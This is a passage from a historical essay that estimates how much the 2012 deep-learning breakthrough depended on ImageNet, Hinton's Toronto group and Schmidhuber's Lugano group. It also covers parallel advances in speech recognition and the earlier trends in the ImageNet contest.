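The figures for LabelMe and Tiny Images come from Deng and colleagues, and the size of CIFAR-10 comes from *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). There is no fixed limit on weights per picture. LeCun's 1989 digit reader had 1.3 weights per picture and AlexNet had 50, and Malik later wrote that fears of memorisation had been overblown. The verdicts for the smallest collections are fairly safe, because a network of AlexNet's size would have had at least 40 times as many weights per picture on them as AlexNet had on ImageNet. The verdict for CIFAR-10 is less certain.

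Malik wrote that Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC did not have enough training data, and that computer vision researchers regarded CIFAR and MNIST's handwritten digits as "toy datasets". So a network that did very well on CIFAR-10 could have been a real advance and still have persuaded few of these researchers.

LabelMe relied on volunteers, who outlined objects and named them however they liked. Li counted only 85 kinds of object with more than 500 pictures each in LabelMe, compared with 6,570 in ImageNet. The ESP game had produced millions of labels by pairing players, who scored when they typed the same word for a picture. But the players mostly typed general words such as "bird", and the game's owners had released only 60,000 of the pictures. If they had released them all, the ESP game might have been the quickest replacement for ImageNet.

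Tiny Images was the only public collection with more pictures than ImageNet. Antonio Torralba's group had sent the words in WordNet to image search engines and kept the results as 32 by 32 pixel thumbnails, without having people check them. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25% of the pictures were labelled correctly. That would be 8 to 20 million pictures, several times as many as in the ImageNet contest, but nobody knew which ones they were. Each thumbnail also had about a fiftieth of the pixels in the pictures that AlexNet used.

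Companies had large collections too. The two in the table belong to face recognition systems from 2014 and 2015. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, 2016) points out that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the pictures were private. A company could have trained a large network on such data, but other researchers would have had to trust its own report of how well the network worked.

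### How many pictures were enough

Mishkin and colleagues also ran the most useful experiment on this question. They took a close copy of AlexNet, shrank the pictures and two of the layers to save time, and trained it from scratch on random fractions of the contest's training set:

| Training pictures | Correct on the first guess |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5% |
| 400,000 | 39.3% |
| 600,000 | 42.5% |
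| 800,000 | 43.8% |
| 1.2 million | 47.1% |

Doubling the number of pictures from 200,000 to 400,000 added 8.8 percentage points to the network's accuracy, but doubling it again added only 4.5. A network trained on 400,000 pictures, a third of ImageNet's contest set, was clearly worse but still useful. With that many, AlexNet would probably have kept part of its ten-point lead in the contest, particularly as its rivals would also have had fewer pictures to train on. With 200,000, about nine times as many as PASCAL VOC had, it might have lost the whole lead.

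The researchers used the same network design for every fraction in the experiment, but a smaller network or stronger measures against memorisation might have done better with few pictures. Every fraction also kept all 1,000 categories, so the smallest had only about 200 pictures per category. A collection with fewer categories would have needed fewer pictures, though success on it would have impressed people less.

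They also tested how accurate the labels had to be by replacing some with random wrong ones. With 5% wrong, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 45.8%, and with 32% wrong it fell to 40.1%. The full set with a third of its labels wrong was thus about as useful as 400,000 correctly labelled pictures. A hurried replacement for ImageNet could have used one or two votes per picture instead of three. Between 74% and 90% of raw search results were wrong, a much higher share than in anything they tested.

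### How soon a replacement could have come

AlexNet used less than a tenth of ImageNet for its main result, so a replacement would have required much less work than the 19 years Li calculated. If 26% of candidates are correct, finding 1.2 million good pictures means checking 4.6 million. Collecting three votes on each, at two pictures per second, takes about 1,900 hours. If only 10% are correct, it takes 5,000 hours. Few people could keep up that pace. At a third of the speed, the work would take between 5,800 and 15,000 hours and cost $58,000 to $150,000 at $10 an hour. A set of 400,000 pictures would have cost a third as much.

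An ordinary research grant could cover the cost of this labour, which was small next to the price of the Virginia Tech cluster. Anyone convinced that the pictures were worth having could have afforded the work.

The services that made it easy to collect and label pictures were recent. Li had used Google's image search for Caltech-101 in 2003. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, opened in 2004 and held more than 3 billion photos by 2009. Amazon announced Mechanical Turk in November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*. Lee is therefore right that LeCun could not have collected enough pictures in the early 1990s at any reasonable cost. A project like ImageNet became practical in about 2006, and Li's team began labelling in July 2008, so nobody else used the roughly two and a half years in which they could have done it first.

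By 2008, though, other groups were already using most of the method. Torralba's group had combined WordNet with image search to build Tiny Images, and Sorokin and Forsyth were paying people on Mechanical Turk to label pictures. Li's team was the first to combine WordNet, image search and paid labelling on a large scale. Without her, somebody could have thought to pay people to clean up part of Tiny Images at full resolution, which would have produced a dataset very similar to ImageNet.

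The dates of later collections suggest how long this might have taken. SUN, a collection of scenes from 2010, had 131,000 pictures, which is probably too few. Two large collections, Places and COCO, appeared in 2014. Places had pictures labelled by type of scene. COCO had 328,000 pictures in which people had outlined 2.5 million objects of 91 kinds, and cutting out each object would have given more than twice as many training examples as the ImageNet contest had. But the people who built these collections had seen ImageNet and AlexNet succeed, and without that example they might have started later or planned smaller collections. ImageNet also left little reason to build a second general collection between 2009 and 2012, so without it someone might have built one sooner.

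AlexNet's other ingredients were in place by 2012, so losing ImageNet would have caused no delay if a replacement had existed by the start of that year. If the field had waited for the collections of 2014, the first convincing result on photographs would have come in 2014 or 2015. The Toronto group could also have labelled its own pictures once it knew that its network needed more of them, but it would then have had to run rival methods on the same pictures and persuade skeptics that the test was fair. A delay of one to three years seems most likely, with some chance of none.

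Russakovsky told Schwarz that "without the data, you can't get the results". That is true for photographs, but she was referring to data in general, and ImageNet was only one possible source. Without ImageNet, deep learning as a whole would have been delayed even less, because speech researchers had their own labelled recordings and Cireşan's group was winning contests with much smaller sets of pictures.

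## Speech recognition: a breakthrough that did not need ImageNet

By the time AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all reduced the errors of their speech recognisers with deep networks trained on recorded speech. This work did not depend on ImageNet, but losing Hinton could have affected it, because researchers at all three companies had worked with his students.

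### The part of the recogniser that changed

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping frames, which typically start a hundredth of a second apart, and describes each frame with a few dozen numbers. Before 2009, most recognisers interpreted these numbers with two kinds of model. A hidden Markov model treats each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three, with a probability of staying in each state or moving to the next. A Gaussian mixture scores how well a frame fits a state, using a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to training examples of that state. The recogniser combines these scores with the likelihood of different word sequences and picks the most probable sentence.

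Gaussian mixtures were easy to train, and decades of work had made them hard to beat. Hinton, Deng and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM described their weaknesses in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). The usual mixtures work best when the numbers describing a frame vary independently, so they gain little from combining several neighbouring frames. They also assume that a single Gaussian produced each frame. A neural network can take in 11 frames at once and use different units for different things happening at the same moment.

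The network replaced only the Gaussian mixture. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given a state, while a network produces the probability of a state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

*p*(sound | state) = *p*(state | sound) × *p*(sound) ÷ *p*(state)

The term *p*(sound) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can leave it out. Suppose the network gives a frame a 60% chance of being silence and a 30% chance of being the start of an "s". If silence makes up 30% of the training frames and the start of an "s" only 3%, silence scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the start of an "s" scores 0.3 ÷ 0.03 = 10, so the frame fits the "s" better.

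The old system also supplied the training labels. Given a recording and its transcript, a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures assigned each frame to its most likely state, and the network learned to predict those states. Nobody had to label frames by hand, but training the network required a good older recogniser.

### From read sentences to telephone calls

The first result came from a small test on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences that researchers had used for years to compare methods. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks of up to eight hidden layers on 462 speakers and tested them on 24 others. Their best network got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method they listed. They presented this in December 2009 at a workshop that Hinton had organised with Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft.

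On its own, this was weak evidence for deep networks. IBM researchers made a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time, using techniques from larger recognisers, and a later system with Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 21.7%. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that the network was only slightly better than Microsoft's best model, which was not a neural network. But the two systems made very different mistakes, which persuaded Microsoft's researchers to continue.

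George Dahl then took the method to Microsoft, where he and his colleagues trained a network on 24 hours of spoken queries to the Bing search engine. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) reported that the share of queries with at least one mistake fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. They also changed what the network predicted. A "t" sounds different after an "s" than at the start of a word, so large recognisers had separate states for each sound in different contexts. Earlier networks had mostly predicted the sound without its context, but Dahl's predicted 761 of these states directly.

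The result that convinced many speech researchers came from recorded telephone conversations, which are harder to transcribe than search queries. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used 309 hours of calls from a public collection called Switchboard and 9,304 context-dependent states. They reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues list the steps in between:

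| System | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, with five more frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| Seven hidden layers, with improved frame labels | 18.6% |
| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

The biggest improvement, about six percentage points, came from using seven hidden layers instead of one. Both networks had 45 million weights, so the difference was not due to size. A Gaussian mixture system could match the final result, but only with 2,000 hours of speech, adjustment to each speaker and several passes over every recording.

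Google and IBM got improvements too, though of very different sizes:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (Microsoft) | 24 | 36.2% of queries | 30.4% | 16% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 18.8% of words | 17.5% | 7% |
| Telephone calls (Microsoft) | 309 | 27.4% of words | 18.5% | 32% |
| YouTube videos (Google) | 1,400 | 52.3% of words | 47.6% | 9% |
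| Voice Input (Google) | 5,870 | 16.0% of words | 12.3% | 23% |

The hours are those used to train the networks. Google's older Voice Input system had been trained on far more speech, which gave the Gaussian mixtures an advantage in that comparison. IBM and Google's YouTube team had tuned their older systems to individual speakers, which may explain why the networks brought them smaller gains. The people who built the networks also reported these results, and outsiders could not check the tests on private company recordings. But the telephone test was public, and the networks did better on all five tasks. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) called the improvement arguably the largest that any single technology had brought to speech recognition.

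### Without ImageNet, and without Hinton

Speech researchers already had the two things that ImageNet gave computer vision, public tests that the whole field used (TIMIT and Switchboard) and plenty of labelled data. At 100 frames a second, 309 hours of telephone calls contain about 111 million frames, roughly 90 times the number of pictures in the ImageNet contest. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so a network learns much less from each one than from a new photograph. Even so, a shortage of data had not held back speech networks, and their breakthrough would have come just as early without ImageNet.

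It is much harder to imagine the breakthrough without Hinton. Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Dahl were his students, and Dahl's work with Microsoft led directly to the telephone result. Navdeep Jaitly, another Toronto doctoral student, was first author of Google's paper (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012, *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*). IBM researchers wrote a paper on TIMIT with Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton in 2011. If Hinton had left the field before 2006, speech recognition and computer vision would both have lost the group that led the way. The two successes are therefore not separate evidence that deep learning was about to happen anyway.

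The speech result was already public by early 2012, so losing Hinton then would not have undone it. If only his speech students had been missing in 2009, the nearest substitute might have been Lee, Pham and colleagues at Stanford, who were already applying a version of Hinton's method to speech in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks* (2009). They classified sounds whose start and end points they already knew, which is easier than recognising continuous speech. Microsoft was also interested, so a delay of one or two years seems likely. But losing Hinton before 2006 would also have removed the method that the Stanford group was using.

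### Bourlard and Morgan's hybrid systems

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models around 1990. Their hybrid systems divided the work between the two in the same way as the later systems, and converted the network's output with the same formula. According to Yu, Seide and Li (2012), these early systems were limited because their networks had only one or two hidden layers and predicted sounds without their context. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not accurately tell thousands of context-dependent states apart.

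Slow computers explain part of this. Training the telephone network took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each pass through the 309 hours of speech. Ten passes, about as many as Google made through its YouTube data, would have needed 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of what it took to train AlexNet. A 1998 computer doing 500 million operations a second would have needed about 19 years to complete them.

The Bing network was much smaller, with roughly 19 million weights, and was trained on 24 hours of speech. Ten passes through that data would have taken the same 1998 computer about eight months, and a computer ten times as fast a little over three weeks. A speech laboratory that knew which design to use could therefore have trained such a network without a graphics card some years before Dahl did.

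The design may not have needed Hinton's best-known contribution to this work, layer-by-layer pretraining, which sets a network's starting weights before it sees any labels. Hinton and colleagues report that a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat the best Gaussian mixtures if it predicted context-dependent states. On the telephone calls, pretraining reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. Someone from the hybrid tradition could have made a worthwhile improvement by changing the network's outputs and using a faster machine, then added more layers later.

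Some people in that tradition were still working on neural networks. Since at least 2000, speech researchers had been using them to produce extra inputs for Gaussian mixtures. In 2006 Petr Schwarz and two colleagues reported an error rate of 21.5% on TIMIT with a system in which one set of networks analysed different stretches of time and bands of frequency, and another combined their outputs. Mohamed and colleagues mention this result in a footnote but leave it out of their comparison because Schwarz had used a larger test set and different definitions of the sounds. The result still shows that speech research had capable neural network researchers outside Hinton's circle.

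These researchers make a long delay less likely, but they had already had many years to try the combination that eventually worked. They were used to small networks, which had an accepted role supporting the standard method. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury admit that the first successful recipe depended on many guesses, and that training was too slow to test each one. Pretraining's main contribution may have been to give people a reason to try many layers at all.

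### Graves's recurrent networks

Alex Graves worked on another approach, recurrent networks, which read frames in order and carry information forward, so they can use earlier sounds without a fixed window of 11 frames. Tony Robinson had pioneered their use in speech, and his 1994 network got 26.1% of TIMIT's sounds wrong, a better score than some methods published fifteen years later. Recurrent networks then fell out of favour because they were difficult to train. When the error signal travels back through many frames, it tends to shrink until the network learns almost nothing from distant sounds.

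Graves used LSTMs, whose running memory keeps the training signal from fading. In 2006, while working with Schmidhuber's Lugano group, he published a way to train them using only the transcript of each recording. Training no longer required an older recogniser to label every frame, because the method added up the probabilities of all the ways the transcript could line up with the recording. This idea owed little to Hinton's pretraining, so it would probably have been developed without him.

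But in 2009 Graves was not close to replacing the commercial recognisers. According to Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, recurrent networks with several hidden layers had beaten every other method on TIMIT by 2013. Graves did that work in Toronto with Mohamed and Hinton, so even this result was not fully independent. Without them he might have needed longer, though faster graphics cards would have helped him wherever he worked.

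If Hinton had left the field before 2006, the breakthrough in speech would probably have come two to five years later. The delay would have been closer to two years if someone in the hybrid tradition had tried predicting context-dependent states soon after 2011, and closer to five if the field had waited for recurrent networks. Neither route needed a new kind of data or chip, so a ten-year delay is hard to believe.

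### Would speech alone have converted computer vision?

Computer vision researchers had some time to react to the speech results before AlexNet. Microsoft publicised the telephone result in August 2011, and *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang 2011), the company's own article, called it a breakthrough. Yu and colleagues presented it again in June 2012 at a general machine learning conference. Yet a few months later all five of Toronto's rivals in the ImageNet contest still used hand-designed features. A year is a short time to change research plans, but this shows that the speech results did not quickly persuade vision researchers to adopt deep learning.

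The speech networks would also have been hard for computer vision researchers to copy directly. Google's took in 11 frames of 40 numbers each, or 440 inputs, while AlexNet took in about 150,000 numbers for each picture. Connecting every input to each of 2,048 units, as a typical speech network did, takes about 0.9 million weights for the speech and 308 million for the picture. Computer vision needed convolutional layers to avoid using so many weights, and the speech results of 2011 were no evidence that those layers would work on large photographs. Computer vision later had some influence on speech recognition, as speech researchers improved their systems with convolutional layers, dropout and the simpler units that AlexNet used.

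Malik had asked for results on pictures that his field already took seriously, which speech tests could not provide. But the speech results could make such an experiment more likely, because they gave companies a commercial reason to pay for large neural networks and hire people who could train them. Google used the same cluster software, DistBelief, for speech networks and its large experiments on pictures. Someone there could have trained a convolutional network on ImageNet without a university group doing it first.

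Without AlexNet, and leaving aside the Lugano group, success in speech would probably have led to a convincing result on photographs within one to three years. Most computer vision researchers would still have waited for that result before switching to neural networks.

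## Two groups, one result: Lugano and Toronto, 2010 to 2012

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, had been training deep networks on graphics cards since about 2010. Its network DanNet won four image contests before the Toronto team's AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in October 2012. The Lugano group had a very similar method a year before the Toronto team, but never entered the ImageNet challenge. This is the closest case to a direct test of whether someone else would have done what the Toronto team did.

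### An old method on a fast chip

When the group started, many researchers doubted that backpropagation alone could train a network with many layers. Gradients tend to shrink as they pass down through the network, so the weights in the lowest layers hardly change. Hinton's students got around this with pretraining. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano asked whether deep networks might just need more training time.

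Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained networks on MNIST's 60,000 training digits. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, with no convolutional layers. Before each pass through the training set, they slightly stretched, rotated and warped all the digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. Training it took almost five days on an Nvidia GTX 280, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the processor alone, training would have taken about six months.

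The network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record, by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, LeCun and colleagues, was 0.39%. Four fewer errors could easily be luck, but Ranzato's method was more complicated and used pretraining. The Lugano group had matched it with plain backpropagation, a bigger network and a gaming card, and concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

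### DanNet and its contests

The group then switched to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that ran 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. For the largest network, one pass through the training pictures took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. Earlier programs of this kind had worked only for certain network designs, but this one let the group freely change the number and size of the layers. It also let them train the same design up to 100 times to see how much the results varied.

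On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny colour photographs, they reduced the error rate from the previous best of 20.4% to 19.5%. Most of their own improvement came from shifting the training pictures by up to 5%, which lowered the error from about 29% to 20%. Tripling the number of filters in each layer then reduced it by less than one percentage point.

This was the network that people later called DanNet. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, a blog post for its tenth anniversary, lists four contests in a row that it won:

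| Contest | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ICDAR | May 2011 | Recognise handwritten Chinese characters |
| IJCNN | August 2011 | Recognise German traffic signs |
| ISBI | Spring 2012 | Outline nerve cells in images of tissue |
| ICPR | September 2012 | Find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue |

He gives scores only for the traffic signs. DanNet got 0.56% of them wrong, while people averaged 1.16%. The next best program was a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun in New York, with 1.69%. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber's own timeline, DanNet made a sixth as many errors as the best method that was not a neural network. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), his survey of the field, puts the human error rate at 1.19% and says the organisers revealed that figure only after the deadline. The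 contest gave two separate groups evidence that convolutional networks could beat hand-designed features by a wide margin, more than a year before AlexNet.

The group also tested its method outside the contests. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained several networks on differently processed copies of the same pictures and averaged their predictions. This method had an error rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10, where the best result from any other group was 18.5%, and 6.5% on handwritten Chinese characters, where the best earlier method had 10.0%.

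### DanNet and AlexNet compared

DanNet was a family of networks with a different design for each task. The one for Chinese characters is the best match for AlexNet, because it had about as much training data:

| Feature | Lugano's network for Chinese characters | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 6 | 8 |
| Weights | About 3.5 million | 60 million |
| What each unit does to its sum | Applies an S-shaped curve | Passes on positive sums, otherwise zero |
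| Dropout | No | Yes |
| Altered training pictures | Shifted, scaled, rotated, warped | Cropped, mirrored, recoloured |
| Input | 48 × 48, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Categories | 3,755 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures | 939,000 | 1.2 million |
| Weight updates | After every picture | After every 128 pictures |
| Hardware | Graphics cards, one network per card | Two graphics cards for one network |

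The layer sizes in the Lugano paper imply a total of 3.5 million weights. Both groups used backpropagation without pretraining, kept only the largest value from each small block of a filter's output (max-pooling), and averaged the predictions of several networks.

Some of the differences were less important than they seem. The Lugano group's deepest convolutional network for digits also had eight layers with weights, so depth was not new. The group's Chinese character task had almost four times as many categories as the ImageNet contest, and the group could evidently handle about a million training pictures too.

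Picture size was probably the most important difference. A 48 by 48 picture is enough for a cropped character or traffic sign, but a photograph shrunk that far loses much of the detail needed to tell dog breeds apart. AlexNet took in 65 times as many numbers per picture. Mishkin and colleagues tested a copy of AlexNet with shrunken pictures and two smaller layers, and its first guess was right 47.1% of the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 62.5% for AlexNet on the 2010 test pictures and 54.3% for the best program with hand-designed features. The comparison is rough because the copy was tested on different pictures, but it suggests that a network limited to small pictures could have lost to the older methods.

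Larger pictures also required much more computation. By the same arithmetic as before, the Lugano network needed about 75 million multiplications per character, a tenth of what AlexNet needed per photograph. One pass through the Chinese characters took 3.4 hours. If that was on one card, the program did roughly 35 billion operations a second. AlexNet's program did about 500 billion on each of its cards, about 14 times as many. At Lugano's speed, training AlexNet once would have taken about five months on one card. A larger network would have used the card more efficiently, but the group would still have had to rewrite much of its program. Updating the weights after every picture also leaves a graphics card with less work to do at once.

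Krizhevsky and Sutskever would also have found it harder to improve their network without the simpler units. If the sixfold speed-up from their test on small pictures also held on ImageNet, a training run with the S-shaped curve would have taken about a month. They could then have fit about 11 runs into a year of continuous training, instead of about 66 with the simpler units.

Dropout is harder to judge. Schmidhuber argues that neither dropout nor the simpler units were really necessary to win vision contests, and he is right about the contests DanNet won, since it used neither. But DanNet's network for Chinese characters had fewer than four weights per training picture, while AlexNet had 50. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without dropout AlexNet memorised its training pictures to a substantial degree, even though they also cropped and mirrored them. A smaller network might have won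 without dropout, but probably by less than ten percentage points.

The Lugano group was therefore one serious project away from a result like AlexNet. It had the basic method, four graphics cards and people who could program them. It still needed a faster program, larger pictures and some protection against memorisation, which might have taken six months to a year. Its papers contain no sign that it had started this work.

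### How the Toronto project began

In March 2025 Google and the Computer History Museum in California released AlexNet's original source code. According to the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), a Google team worked on the release for five years. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), a history published with the release, Hsu notes that many programs called AlexNet online are reconstructions from the paper, and that Google's team had to help identify the right version.

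Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and he saw ImageNet as the opportunity to show this. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow student, to train a convolutional network on the dataset. Krizhevsky already had a program for training such networks on CIFAR-10 with a graphics card. He extended it to use several cards at once and ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. For about a year he adjusted the settings and retrained the network until it beat its competitors.

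An abstract on the conference website seems to describe an earlier version of this work. In it, Krizhevsky and colleagues report a network with 500,000 units and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test pictures. The network in the finished paper has 650,000 units and an error of 17.0%. Even the earlier version had a much lower error than the 25.7% that the best hand-designed features achieved on the same pictures, so the team didn't need the last improvements to win.

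Hsu's account makes the result look fragile at the start, because it depended on two students. Sutskever wanted to try ImageNet, and Krizhevsky was exceptionally good at programming graphics cards. Alone, Krizhevsky might have stayed with small pictures, and Sutskever would have needed someone else to write the program, though other people in Toronto knew the methods. Nitish Srivastava and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, for example, helped develop dropout and entered the ImageNet contest's object-detection task in 2013.

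### How independent the two groups were

The groups knew each other's work. The 2011 Lugano paper cited Krizhevsky's master's thesis, which had introduced CIFAR-10. The 2012 Toronto paper cited the Lugano group's record on handwritten digits, which it described as close to human performance, and called one of Cireşan's designs "somewhat similar" to its own.

But Toronto did not need Lugano's program. Krizhevsky had written a convolutional network for graphics cards by April 2009, almost two years before DanNet. Scherer and Behnke had also done so by then. Lugano took max-pooling from later work by Scherer and Behnke's group. At least three groups therefore combined convolutional networks with graphics cards within about two years, so a long delay in that step is very unlikely.

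Lugano may also have influenced how Toronto trained its networks. Hinton's group had long relied on pretraining, but by early 2011 Cireşan had shown twice that deep networks could set records without it. This may have made Krizhevsky and Sutskever more willing to train a large network directly on labelled pictures. Nobody has documented that it did, and ImageNet had so many labels that they had less reason to use pretraining anyway. Without the Lugano group, AlexNet would probably still have come in 2012 or a few months later.

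### Did the revolution begin in Lugano?

Schmidhuber says that DanNet triggered the revolution in 2011. It won every contest it entered in 2011 and 2012, and for a while no other deep convolutional network won any. He thinks the only really important task at the time was to speed up known training methods with graphics cards, which his group had done. He adds that companies had taken great interest since 2011, and that the steelmaker ArcelorMittal worked with his group on detecting defects in steel.

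Hsu calls DanNet a milestone but replies that its results "were on smaller datasets and were not able to move the field". Hinton reviewed Hsu's history and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications, so it is not a neutral source. It also dates all four of DanNet's wins to 2011, but two came in 2012. Schmidhuber is not neutral either, because he is defending his own group's priority.

The ImageNet entries of 2012 support Hsu. DanNet had beaten people at reading traffic signs more than a year before the deadline, and Schmidhuber's group presented it at the leading computer vision conference in the summer of 2012. Yet all of Toronto's rivals still used hand-designed features. The traffic sign result had given them plenty of time to react, though the conference came only about two months before the deadline. After AlexNet, most entrants switched to neural networks within a year.

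One reason may be the kind of pictures involved. Engineers design traffic signs to be easy to tell apart, and most computer vision researchers did not work on Chinese handwriting or breast tissue. They could accept DanNet's results and still believe that neural networks would fail on ordinary photographs, with cluttered backgrounds and objects seen from any angle. CIFAR-10 did contain such photographs, and DanNet's lead there was large, but many of these researchers considered CIFAR-10 a toy dataset.

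Schmidhuber's date is right if "the revolution" means the first strong results for deep networks in vision contests, but not if it means the field's switch to deep learning. There is little sign of that switch before October 2012, and DanNet alone might have taken several more years to cause it.

The Lugano group had the strongest record in vision contests, but no team from Lugano appears among the 2010 to 2014 entrants in ImageNet, the most important one. The group's funding may help explain this. The Swiss government's innovation agency paid for the digit and object recognition work through a project called "Intelligent Fill in Form", which suggests the aim was to read handwritten forms. In 2012 the group moved to medical images and won the breast cancer contest 20 days before the ImageNet deadline.

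### AlexNet and the earlier trend

Another way to estimate the delay is to ask when programs with hand-designed features would have matched AlexNet. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technological progress, has done part of this calculation. The winning error fell 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which is 7 points lower, or about three more years of progress at that rate.

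An error rate usually becomes harder to reduce as it gets smaller, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also compares AlexNet with two trends other than a steady drop in percentage points. AlexNet was four years ahead of a trend in which the error falls by the same proportion each year, and six years ahead of a trend in which 1/error rises by the same amount each year. It was no more than ten years ahead of any of the three trends.

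A trend drawn through two points can change completely with a third. If the trend runs from the 2010 winner to Tokyo's 26.2%, the best rival score of 2012, progress without neural networks looks much slower:

| Assumed trend | Years ahead, from the 2010 and 2011 winners | Years ahead, from the 2010 winner and Tokyo's 2012 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same drop in percentage points each year | 3 | 10 |
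| Same proportional drop each year | 4 | 13 |
| Same rise in one divided by the error | 6 | 17 |

Two years of results are therefore compatible with a jump of anywhere from 3 to 17 years, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Some of the progress from 2010 to 2011 may also have come from teams getting used to a new contest. The categories changed from year to year, but a later program with hand-designed features improved on the 2010 winner by a similar amount on the 2010 pictures, from 28.2% to 25.7%.

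The scores of individual teams suggest that the slower trend is closer to the truth. Tokyo's error fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, but it was only catching up with other teams. Xerox's European laboratory had an error of 33.6% in 2010, won with 25.8% in 2011, and rose to 27.1% in 2012. Oxford had 27.0% in 2012. By then, all three groups were at about 26 or 27% with different versions of the older approach, and they seemed to be approaching its limit.

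These figures measure only how long hand-designed features would have needed to catch up. Another neural network could have arrived long before that.

### Who else was ready

New York University had the strongest candidates. LeCun had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, and the network he built with Sermanet had come second to DanNet among the programs in the traffic sign contest. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at the same university, had published work in 2011 on training networks with graphics cards. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, Sermanet, LeCun and colleagues had an error rate of 14.2%, and Zeiler and Fergus had 13.5%. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won with 11.7%. People from this university produced three of the five best entries.

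They had Toronto's paper to learn from, and Clarifai used dropout, so their 2013 scores are better than they could have managed alone. None of them had entered the ImageNet classification contest before. But they had working programs, graphics cards and experience with images larger than those of digits, and the results in speech and on traffic signs would have given them more reason to try. Without AlexNet, one of these teams could plausibly have beaten hand-designed features in 2013 or 2014. Its error rate might have been nearer 20% than 14%, still clearly better than the older methods' 26%.

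Google was the next most likely, provided it switched to labelled pictures. It had the computers and an interest in image search, and it employed Ranzato, who had set records with LeCun on handwritten digits.

A 2014 entry gives some idea of how well Lugano's design could do on ImageNet. Ben Graham of the University of Warwick, working alone, had an error rate of 17.5%, about one percentage point worse than AlexNet. The official list of entries credits his earlier work and that of Schmidhuber's group, but does not mention the Toronto paper. Graham had newer hardware and knew that AlexNet had succeeded, but his result suggests that Toronto's exact method was not the only one that could have worked.

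If the Toronto team had been missing from 2011 on, the first convincing result on ImageNet would most likely have come one to two years later. Three years is possible if LeCun and Fergus's teams in New York had stayed with smaller problems and Google with unlabelled pictures. Removing the Lugano group as well would have added little delay, since it was not working towards ImageNet and the New York teams had their own programs. Removing the New York teams too would have mattered much more, and the delay could have grown to two to four years. The result would then most likely have come from Google or from someone who tried Lugano's published method on photographs.

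## The researchers who stayed with neural networks

The researchers most likely to have taken the Toronto team's place in 2012 worked in New York and at Google. But LeCun, who led the work in New York, had spent a year as Hinton's postdoc, and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's neural network project, belonged to a research programme that Hinton directed. So even if the delay without the Toronto team had been short, the delay without Hinton, or without everyone around him, could have been much longer. The length of that delay depends on who else kept working on neural networks from the mid-1990s to 2006, when most machine learning researchers preferred other methods.

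### Why most researchers left

Neural networks had some commercial success in the 1990s. Understanding AI cites an estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did poorly on larger and more complex pictures. Researchers also had an attractive alternative, the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs while LeCun worked there.

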